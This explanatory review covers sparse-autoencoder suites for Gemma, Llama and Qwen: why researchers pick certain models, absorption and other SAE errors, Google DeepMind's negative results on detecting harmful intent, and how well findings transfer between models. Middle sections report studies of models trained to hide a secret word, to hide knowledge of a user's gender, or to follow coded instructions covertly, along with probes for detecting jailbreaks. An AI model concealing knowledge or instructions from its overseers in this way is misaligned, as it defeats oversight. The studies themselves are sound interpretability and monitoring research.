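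Upadhyaya and Sikdar also switched off five harm features while the models answered prompts in Hindi. The share of harmful answers fell from 27% to 8% in Llama, 51% to 20% in Qwen and 11% to 8% in Gemma. Llama and Qwen also drifted out of Hindi, while Gemma didn't. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they used the same mismatched SAEs to choose the features and switch them off. Training SAEs for Gemma by the same recipe would be a fairer test, but it would require the work that using released SAEs avoids.

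### Other reasons to choose Gemma

Gemma 2 2B's size doesn't explain why researchers choose it over other small models, since Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and several Qwen models also fit on one gaming card. In the count by Dong and colleagues, researchers used 7B and 8B models far more than any others, and 2B isn't among the ten most common sizes. A tight budget can still explain why many SAE studies use models smaller than 7B, especially when researchers have to train dozens of SAEs.

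Qwen's open-weight models use Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than Google's custom terms for Gemma 2. If licences determined which models researchers chose, SAE research would lean towards Qwen rather than Gemma 2.

Model quality doesn't explain much of the concentration either. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* names quality as the main reason for the success of Chinese open models and lists licence and size among the secondary reasons. SAE researchers seem to care less about quality. GPT-2 Small was weak even by the standards of 2023, yet *Shaped SAEs* used it in late 2026.

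SAE researchers may simply choose models that are popular in general. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 open models. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Llama models 476 million. The report also lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Llama 3.1 8B leads its class, with 152 million downloads for the instruct version, so general popularity could explain why Llama Scope exists and is steadily used. The lists also include Gemma 3 1B and 12B, but not Gemma 2 2B, 9B or 27B, even though several of the SAE studies above use Gemma 2 2B.

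Google's own total for Gemma is much higher, at more than a billion downloads. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* reports this total and more than 100,000 variants published by developers. But in Lambert and Brand's data, all American models together had 723 million downloads by March 2026, of which Gemma and every other American family except Llama had 247 million. Google may be counting later months, other websites or the variants. Whatever the reason for the difference, a family total can't explain the use of Gemma 2 2B in particular.

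Download counts are also only a rough guide to what people use. Hugging Face records every request for a model's files, so automated software tests can inflate the numbers, especially for small models. This may help explain why Pythia 160M, from 2023, has 13 million downloads and ranks in the top ten for its size.

Geography is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimates that in 2026, among papers using one model family, 37% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers that used open models in ways that require the weights. US organisations contributed to 64% of them and Chinese organisations to 38%. If SAE research leans at least as far towards the US, we would expect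 it to use Qwen less even without any companion releases. But geography doesn't easily explain why researchers outside China would favour Gemma for SAE research when they use Llama much more in other work.

Comparability with earlier papers and teaching material are both reasons to choose Gemma 2 2B, and both are partly results of the Gemma Scope release. Gemma Scope supplied the transcoders that let students trace circuits on that model in a free notebook, and it gives researchers existing SAEs to compare new ones with. An estimate of a suite's effect that holds these two factors constant will therefore be too low. The two factors can also attract research to a model without a suite, as they did with GPT-2, which was used in courses and early circuit papers before the suites were released.

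Some of the association may come from Google DeepMind's own papers. The company has a large interpretability team, whose members would probably study Gemma whether or not they published their tools. A fair count would separate their papers from everyone else's.

Together, the rival explanations account for the preference for small models, the use of Llama 3.1 8B and part of the absence of Qwen. They explain the use of Gemma 2 2B less well, because it has neither the best licence nor the most downloads. Its main advantage is the range of SAEs and benchmark scores that already exist for it.

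### How to separate the causes

One test of causation is to compare how often researchers chose a model before and after its suite appeared. This is almost impossible for Gemma 2 because the model and its suite came out so close together. Later releases offer better chances to make the comparison.

| Model | Model released | Suite released | Time without a suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Mid-2024 | July 2024 | A few weeks |
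| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | About 3 months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | About 9 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 2026 | About a year |

A simple before-and-after count would still mislead, because interest in a whole family can rise or fall for other reasons. It needs a similar model without a suite for comparison. Qwen3 comes close to providing one. Qwen-Scope covers the 1.7B model but not the 4B. The two have the same developer and came out together, and Lambert and Brand's lists give them similar downloads, 39 million and 46 million. The effect could be estimated as

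(papers on 1.7B after ÷ papers on 1.7B before) ÷ (papers on 4B after ÷ papers on 4B before)

With invented numbers, if papers on the 1.7B model rose from 40 to 100 and papers on the 4B model from 50 to 75, the ratio of their growth would be 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.7. The 1.7B model, which has the suite, would then have about 70% more papers than if its count had grown at the 4B model's rate. Qwen3 4B already had transcoders and support in Neuronpedia's circuit tracer, so this comparison would tend to understate the effect of having tools.

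It would also help to compare SAE papers with papers that train a simple classifier on activations, which doesn't require an SAE. If Gemma 3's share rose after December 2025 in SAE papers but stayed level in classifier papers, Gemma Scope 2 would be the likely cause. If it rose equally in both, the model's general popularity would be a better explanation. The total number of SAE papers would help show whether a suite leads to new studies or only shifts them from one model to another.

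Much of the data for such a test already exists. Dong and colleagues have published theirs, so someone could pick out the interpretability papers, sort them by method and count the models in each. The ACL Anthology includes BlackboxNLP, the interpretability workshop where the Gemma Scope paper appeared, but not papers from the general machine-learning conferences. The data also end in June 2026, two months after the release of Qwen-Scope. Most studies take longer than that to plan, run and publish, so a test on Qwen3 will need later papers.

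## What has shared use of the suites found, and which errors does it spread?

Early safety research with Gemma Scope examined why language models make up facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether Gemma 2 recognises the person or thing in a question. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the 2B and 9B models complete facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

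At the last token of each name, they calculated a score for every SAE feature:

(share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A high score marks a feature for known entities, and a strongly negative score marks one for unknown entities. The researchers wanted features that work for all four entity types, so they judged each feature by the type on which it did worst. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the two best features is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the other is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

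They then asked 100 questions about unknown entities to the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often than usual. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

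The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so those tests mainly show the effects of forcing the feature. The removal test is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and, using Llama Scope, in Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have to train an SAE for either family.

### Finding a word that a model hides

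In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma Scope could reveal something a model had learned to conceal. They trained 20 copies of the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it, even when the player guesses correctly. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

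The researchers ran a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 32 while each model gave its hints, and took the five features with the highest average strength as guesses. They compared this with the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the model's final weight matrix to show which words already score highly. They also tried methods that don't use the model's internals. A method succeeded on a word if at least one of ten attempts found it.

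| Method | Guesses per attempt | Secret words found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1 | 0% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", after three turns of play | 1 | 70% |
| Giving the hints to another model | 1 | 95% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 5 | 55% |

The SAE revealed secret words that direct questioning never did, but the logit lens revealed more and needs no training. The researchers note that the logit lens suits single-token secrets. They also doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model with a hidden objective, since giving hints would not be its goal.

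Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues continued this work in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), choosing models that already had public SAEs. They trained new word-hiding models, versions of Gemma 2 9B that act on the user's gender while denying that they know it, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows coded instructions without revealing them. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret. SAE features generally helped it, but it did better when the researchers wrote the start of the secret-keeping model's reply or had that model write the user's next message. Each method exposed the gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time.

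An earlier draft overstated how well the methods that read internals worked, because training on a small set of similar conversations had left unusually clear traces of the secret in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The 55% and 75% in the table may be too high for the same reason.

Other researchers can reuse the word-hiding models as well as the SAEs. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests 21 of these models with a method that needs no SAE. The method groups activations into regions and picks out those that appear only after a model is trained to hide a word. In 17 of the models, at least one of these regions had the hidden word among its four closest words. Someone who didn't know the hidden word would still have to choose between regions.

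Gemma Scope saved all these researchers from having to train SAEs, but two people who helped create the suite, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-authored the hallucination study and both studies by Cywiński and colleagues.

### What the Qwen team did with its suite

The Qwen team used its own SAEs to correct faults in its models. In one example in *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model drifts into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked features by their strength on the faulty answer, found a strong Chinese-language feature (6159), and suppressed it. The new answer stayed in English. In another example, adding feature 36398 made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. These are single cases without a baseline, so they don't show how often the method works or whether a clearer prompt would do as well.

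Suppressing a feature this way has to be done every time the model runs. To make the change last, the team penalizes language-specific features during fine-tuning. To reduce endless repetition, it strengthens repetition features to generate repetitive examples, then uses reinforcement learning to discourage the behavior. It also classifies toxic text in several languages with a simple rule based on selected features. The natural alternatives are ordinary fine-tuning and a classifier trained directly on activations, neither of which needs an SAE.

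Another use is comparing benchmarks without running many models on them. The team records which features are active at the last token of each question. Two of its example questions ask what percentage of a person's thread spools are blue and what percentage of a person's socks are red. If many questions activate the same features, the benchmark may be testing the same skill repeatedly.

### The same feature in different hands

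Cywiński and colleagues identify feature 9936 at layer 32 as the one for "smile". Because anyone can download the same SAE, another group can test the feature on new text, switch it off, or find that the label is too narrow.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate from the weights which words a feature makes more likely, rather than looking at the texts on which it is active. They publish feature numbers so that others can check them, such as 2250 for "trust" and 7099 for "your" at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B. On average, only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B favour a clear group of related words. Liu and Deng argue that the usual labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does to the model's computation.

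Since every SAE file has its own numbering, researchers also need to give the model, layer, site, dictionary size and sparsity level.

### Absorption and splitting

Researchers who use the same SAE also get the same mistakes. One common mistake is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a model represents "Rome" with the direction c, for "city", and "Paris" with c + p, where p is specific to Paris. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with a "city" feature and a "Paris" feature can rebuild the activation for "Paris" in two ways:

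| | "City" feature adds | "Paris" feature adds | Error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | c | p | 0 | 2λ |
| Absorption | nothing | c + p | 0 | λ |

Both copies are perfect, but absorption uses one fewer feature, so training favours it. The encoder can produce absorption by detecting cities with c − p, which is 1 for Rome and 0 for Paris. Someone searching for cities with the "city" feature will then miss Paris, and the label won't show this exception. A safety monitor built on a feature for dangerous chemicals could miss a common one in the same way.

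Feature splitting is a related problem. In a larger dictionary, a "city" feature might split into "European city" and "Asian city", leaving no feature for cities in general. A researcher who switches off "European city" and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of a city.

All studies that use the same Gemma Scope SAE share its gaps. If two groups both find that its "city" feature doesn't activate on Paris, their agreement isn't evidence about how Gemma represents Paris. Experiments that change the model directly are less affected. When Ferrando and colleagues removed a direction from the weights, the model's refusals changed, and that result doesn't depend on what else the SAE missed.

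Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, to reduce these problems. The start of the dictionary has to work as a smaller SAE on its own. With just two sizes, the training objective is roughly

‖x − x′(small)‖² + ‖x − x′(full)‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Suppose the small dictionary contains "city" but not "Paris". With separate features, it rebuilds c but not p, so the total is 1 + 2λ. With absorption, it rebuilds neither, so the total is 2 + λ. Separate features now give the lower total when λ is below 1. The same effect should keep broad features from disappearing when a larger dictionary adds narrower ones.

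It isn't clear how much this helps in practice. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement of the suite that Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". McDougall and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper, where they list whether it helps with splitting as an open question.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already do something useful better than existing methods.

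The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether a user wanted to do harm, even when the request came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of words in a harmful text.

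The baseline was a linear probe, which calculates

score = w · x + b

from an activation x, here at layer 20 of the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B. Training chooses the direction w and the offset b from labelled examples. The SAE classifiers used the same kind of formula but could draw on only a few feature strengths. The team expected this restriction to help on new kinds of prompt, because a classifier with a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

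Instead, the linear probe generalized better. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Classifiers with a single Gemma Scope feature couldn't fit the training examples well. With about 20 features, they did well on prompts like those in training but noticeably worse on the new ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's copy of each activation also did worse than one trained on the original, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

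SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simple methods to find such accidental patterns as well as SAEs did. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when compared with a stronger baseline. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent of Google DeepMind's.

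Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Besides their results on one task, they cited other groups' disappointing results in using SAEs to steer models and make them forget information, as well as SAE flaws such as absorption. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a rule based on a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. He thought a fairer test would have a person inspect the features and exclude the misleading ones. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap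 suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a test of whether features are real, but it isn't a reason to choose an SAE for detecting harmful intent.

### Why the team released a larger suite

Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. All six people who wrote its technical paper had also worked on the negative results. McDougall and colleagues explain that more researchers were using SAEs to study complex behaviour and trace computations, and that outsiders had done good work with the first suite, but they remained "less excited" about designing new kinds of SAE. This is consistent with the March decision, since a group can stop trying to improve a tool and still publish it for exploratory research.

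The team also applied what it had learned from the old suite's failures to the new one. In March, fine-tuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on real chats had made them better at detecting harmful requests, and the team fine-tuned the new instruct SAEs the same way.

Another change targeted features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. The first suite's penalty depended only on average activity, so two features each active on 10% of tokens received the same penalty as one active on 1% and another on 19%. Smith and colleagues tried adding a penalty on the squared frequencies, which sum to 0.020 for the even pair and 0.036 for the uneven one. McDougall and colleagues used a version of this penalty and eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens.

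In the same online discussion as Marks, a commenter objected that frequent features might represent something real that is common. Splitting them would then make the SAE look tidier but represent the model less accurately. The Google DeepMind researchers agreed this was plausible.

Gemma Scope 2 doesn't settle the disagreement about usefulness. Its published evaluations cover reconstruction, sparsity and how well a model can explain the features. The paper's open problems still include finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

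### SAEs with random parts

High scores on the usual quality measures may also be too easy to achieve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some of their parts random during training. If the measures showed whether an SAE had found the model's real features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher.

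One version had a random decoder that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Labelling text with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
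| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The editing test might involve making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. In the labelling test, guessing would score 0.50. A random encoder can score higher because, among more than 70,000 features, some will match a category by chance.

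Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on labelling and 20 of 30 on editing. According to the paper's summary, the random versions "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for labelling and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different random versions, and none of the three did well on everything.

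The version with the best editing score is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times its length, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned part of that size can matter a great deal. Still, raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduced the editing score only to 0.68, so the room for learning doesn't fully explain the result.

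The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to test how many of them SAEs would recover. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. Those three included JumpReLU, which both Gemma suites use, and Matryoshka. TopK recovered 43%, but it had no such advantage on real activations. The test was hard, with about 20 directions active at once in only 100 dimensions. By comparison, the Gemma Scope SAE in Wu's notebook averages about 71 active features in 2,304 dimensions.

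Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and didn't test Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope. They present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. Their criticism applies to the public suites because similar scores are the main evidence of the suites' quality. A good score is weaker evidence than it seems unless researchers also report a partly random SAE's score.

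### Small changes that reorder the features

Li's November 2026 study concerns the graphs that researchers use to trace computations between layers. These graphs go wrong when switching off one feature changes which features are active at the next layer, as it usually did in Li's tests. The following invented example shows why, for a TopK SAE that keeps two features:

| Feature at next layer | Score before | Strength before | Score after | Actual strength after | Graph's prediction |
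|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 0 | 2.95 |
| C | 2.90 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

The scores of B and C barely move, but C replaces B in the top two. Although the graph predicts almost no change, B's strength falls from 3 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 3.

Li found that when switching off one feature altered the set of active features, those entering or leaving the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in feature strengths, measured by squared size. Li's corrected version updates all the scores and then chooses the top features again. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, this reduced the typical error in predicting the change from 74% of the change's size to 12%.

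But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output would change in a test of subject-verb agreement. When the SAE's selection rule swaps one feature for another, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation changes more than the activation itself. Some of the sudden changes therefore come from that rule rather than the model, so a graph that describes the SAE more accurately can be a less accurate description of the model.

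Li tested only Pythia SAEs, so the figures may not apply to the Gemma, Llama or Qwen suites. But Qwen-Scope also uses TopK, and JumpReLU features still jump from zero when they cross their thresholds. Circuit-tracer uses transcoders, which would need a separate test.

### When a second suite would reveal the error

A second suite can expose an error that comes from how one team trained its SAEs. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their Gemma Scope work with Llama Scope, whose SAEs a different team trained on different text with a different sparsity rule. A result that depended on a quirk of Gemma Scope's training would probably not have replicated.

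The same check is much weaker for absorption. The SAEs in both suites are trained to use few features, so both suites can have a "city" feature that doesn't activate on Paris. Two TopK suites could likewise produce the same misleading graph. To expose errors in the method, researchers need a comparison that doesn't depend on it, such as a linear probe, a partly random SAE or a direct change to the model.

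Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test included both kinds of check. Fine-tuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on chats closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, so that half came from how the team had trained the suite. Training new SAEs entirely on chats did no better. The remaining gap could come from the method or from another choice these SAEs shared, and testing another suite built the same way wouldn't show which.

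## Do findings and tools carry over to other models?

Ferrando and colleagues' findings about known and unknown entities carried over from Gemma 2 to Llama 3.1 8B, but their tool, Gemma Scope, did not, so they had to switch to Llama Scope. Conversely, an SAE might work well on a fine-tuned copy of a model even though the copy behaves so differently that earlier findings no longer hold.

### When is a mechanism the same?

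If head 7 in layer 10 copies names in one model, the head in that position in another model is unlikely to do the same, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. But some head in the second model's middle layers might copy names. Trott proposes five ways a mechanism in one model could correspond to one in another.

| Kind of match | What the two mechanisms share |
|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job |
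| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | They form at a similar point in training |
| Relation | They connect to other components in the same way |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott treats a match in function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. Other kinds of match make the claim stronger and more specific. Induction heads largely meet four of the five kinds. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths, and work with a second head that attends to the previous token.

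Trott then measured timing and position for a simpler component, the 1-back head, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. In a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i−1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A(i, i−1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the previous token. Trott calculated this on ten short English stories for nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 checkpoints. Since the checkpoints were already public, a laptop was enough.

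In all four model sizes, 1-back heads formed around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score at each checkpoint. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The position of the strongest head was less consistent. In the 14M model, for example, it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

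The agreement on timing is a little less impressive than 95% sounds, because every model starts with low scores and ends with high ones. Any set of models that changed at roughly the same time would fit one curve well. Trott also measured only where attention goes, not what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. All the models had the same architecture and training text, so this was about the easiest available test of whether the findings generalize.

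Whether two circuits look alike can also depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from small transformers trained to choose the next step of a proof. The overlap between two circuits was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared connections, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties the same way, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply.

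### A replication on a newer model

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues tested whether a finding from GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B also held in Llama 3.1 8B. In the original study, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with the fact, "Apple", or copy the false claim, "Google". Ortu and colleagues concluded that a few specialised attention heads largely determine which word the model produces. Heads that favour the fact do so mainly by suppressing the copied word.

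Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly. They then repeated the experiment with corrected datasets, and the main findings held on both original models.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the fact and the false claim still competed, but the specialised heads were much harder to find. Multiplying the relevant attention of two heads by five in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, while changing the most influential heads in Llama raised it only from 15% to 22%. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B isn't much larger than Pythia 6.9B. Llama may spread this function across more heads, or the logit lens, the method used to find the heads, may miss the important ones.

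Some of the original findings didn't even carry over to other prompts on the same model. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the fact half the time without any change to its heads. They also found that more than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, where a product's name often reveals its maker, as in "Honda Aviator". For most other subjects, the model still favored the false claim over the fact after they boosted the two heads. A researcher who changes the model and the prompts together can't tell which change caused a failure.

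Barez and colleagues find better support for weak universality, the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models, than for strong universality, the idea that models' internal representations converge on one form. The Llama result is consistent with this, as is Tigges and colleagues' finding that the algorithm in Pythia stays stable while the heads involved change.

### Does a method that works on one model work on another?

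Many interpretability findings are about methods, such as the finding that an SAE can reveal a word a model has learned to hide. Researchers often test a method on a model organism, which is a model they have trained to have an unusual behaviour, and check whether the method detects that behaviour. For example, Cywiński and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to hide a word.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers used seven training recipes and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a method might do better on one model just because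 its quirk was stronger.

They then tried to detect the quirks with four methods, including the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training recipes produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. The rankings of recipes for OLMo and Gemma were largely similar for the Italian food quirk but differed substantially for the cake quirk. Shuffling the training data made little difference, though they tested this only on the cake quirk.

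How often the activation oracles identified a quirk depended heavily on the training recipe. They identified it 41% of the time on average in models with directly trained quirks, but 16% of the time in another 96 models that had learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The rate fell to about 11% with the most realistic recipe, which mixed examples of the quirk into OLMo's original preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers. This recipe requires the developer to publish its post-training data, as Ai2 does for OLMo.

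SAEs did poorly. An earlier summary of the project, also called *The Model Organism Lottery*, presented SAE results for Gemma 3 1B alongside those from the other methods. The later paper moves the SAE results to an appendix because the researchers found "little valid signal" in them.

These were small models with harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a dangerous one. The training recipes may also have changed the models in ways other than adding the quirk. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether a model keeps its general abilities and has natural-looking activations. It lists the Lottery among studies that report only how often the intended behaviour appears, although Szablewski and colleagues did check a sample of outputs for basic coherence. Despite these limits, the Lottery results are a good reason not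 to expect the SAE success rate of 55% on the word-hiding Gemma models to hold for another base model or training recipe.

### How far an SAE carries

An SAE is most likely to work on new input to the same model, or on a version of the model with only slightly different weights. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using fairly short passages. They reported that the SAEs generalised to longer passages and to the instruct version.

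In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether an SAE trained on a base model works on its chat version. They replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model.

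Reusing SAEs between base and chat models failed on Gemma 1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. A researcher who wants to reuse an SAE can therefore start by comparing the two sets of weights, which requires no training. The SAEs also failed on a few activations of unusual length, such as those at the marker that opens a text. These made up less than 1% of the total, but they caused errors further on, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of much of their analysis.

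Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task. In the harmful-request test by Smith and colleagues, base-model SAEs did worse than the same SAEs after further training on chats.

There seem to be no published figures on how well an SAE trained on one version of a model family reconstructs the activations of the next version. In many cases the SAE wouldn't run on the newer model because the activations are a different size. For example, they have 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 2,560 in Gemma 3 4B.

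Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model's weights have changed. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B as an instruct model without a new base model, so it may share its pretraining with Llama 3.1 70B. If it does, Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 might work on both, and someone could test this on NDIF without training anything.

An SAE can't serve an unrelated family unless researchers first translate one model's activations into the other's.

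### Moving features with a learned map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such translations between models of different sizes in the same family. They ran both models on the same text and trained two simple maps, one in each direction:

large to small: h ↦ P↓h + b↓

small to large: h ↦ P↑h + b↑

Training pushes each map's output close to the other model's real activation at the same token. It also penalises the maps if mapping a vector into the other model's activation space and back doesn't return the original vector.

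To use the small model's SAE on the large model, the researchers map an activation down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. They don't have to run these as three separate steps, because the maps can merge with the SAE's own matrices. If the encoder reads activations directly, as in the published Gemma Scope files, the new SAE has

W_enc′ = W_enc P↓ and b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W_dec′ = P↑ W_dec and b_dec′ = P↑ b_dec + b↑

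The features keep their numbers, so feature 10004 in the new SAE is a translation of feature 10004 in the old one. Without further training, however, the translated SAEs are much less accurate:

| Small model → large model | Variance left unexplained on small model | After transfer to large model | Added prediction loss on small model | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
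| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable because Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers, and a map from 2,304 numbers can reach only 2,304 independent directions. The translated SAE can't describe anything the larger model represents in the remaining 1,280 directions.

A translated SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, starting from one reduced the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%. That figure accounts for learning the maps, which took about 1% as much compute as training a full SAE, but it assumes that somebody has already trained an SAE for the smaller model. For small dictionaries, learning the maps can take more compute than it saves.

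The maps can also move a single direction, such as one that makes a model answer in another language. Chen and colleagues found language directions in Gemma 2 2B, moved them to Gemma 2 9B, and compared them with directions found in the 9B model itself. These are the shares of answers in the intended language for five of the 20 languages:

| Language | Direction from the 9B model | Direction moved from the 2B model |
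|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Languages that are common in web text generally transferred better. Oddly, the borrowed direction worked far better than the 9B model's own for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The method for finding directions evidently failed for those languages in the 9B model, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the map alone.

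To learn which features transfer best, Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2 features by whether they stayed active when a language model changed a sentence's topic but kept its form. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, stayed active, while semantic features, such as one for food, did not. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Safety researchers mostly care about semantic features, so they would need to check each one after transferring it.

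All these pairs come from one family and use the same tokenizer. Llama and Qwen split text differently, so their tokens don't line up one to one, and there is no simple way to pair their activations for training. Chen and colleagues leave transfer between families to future work.

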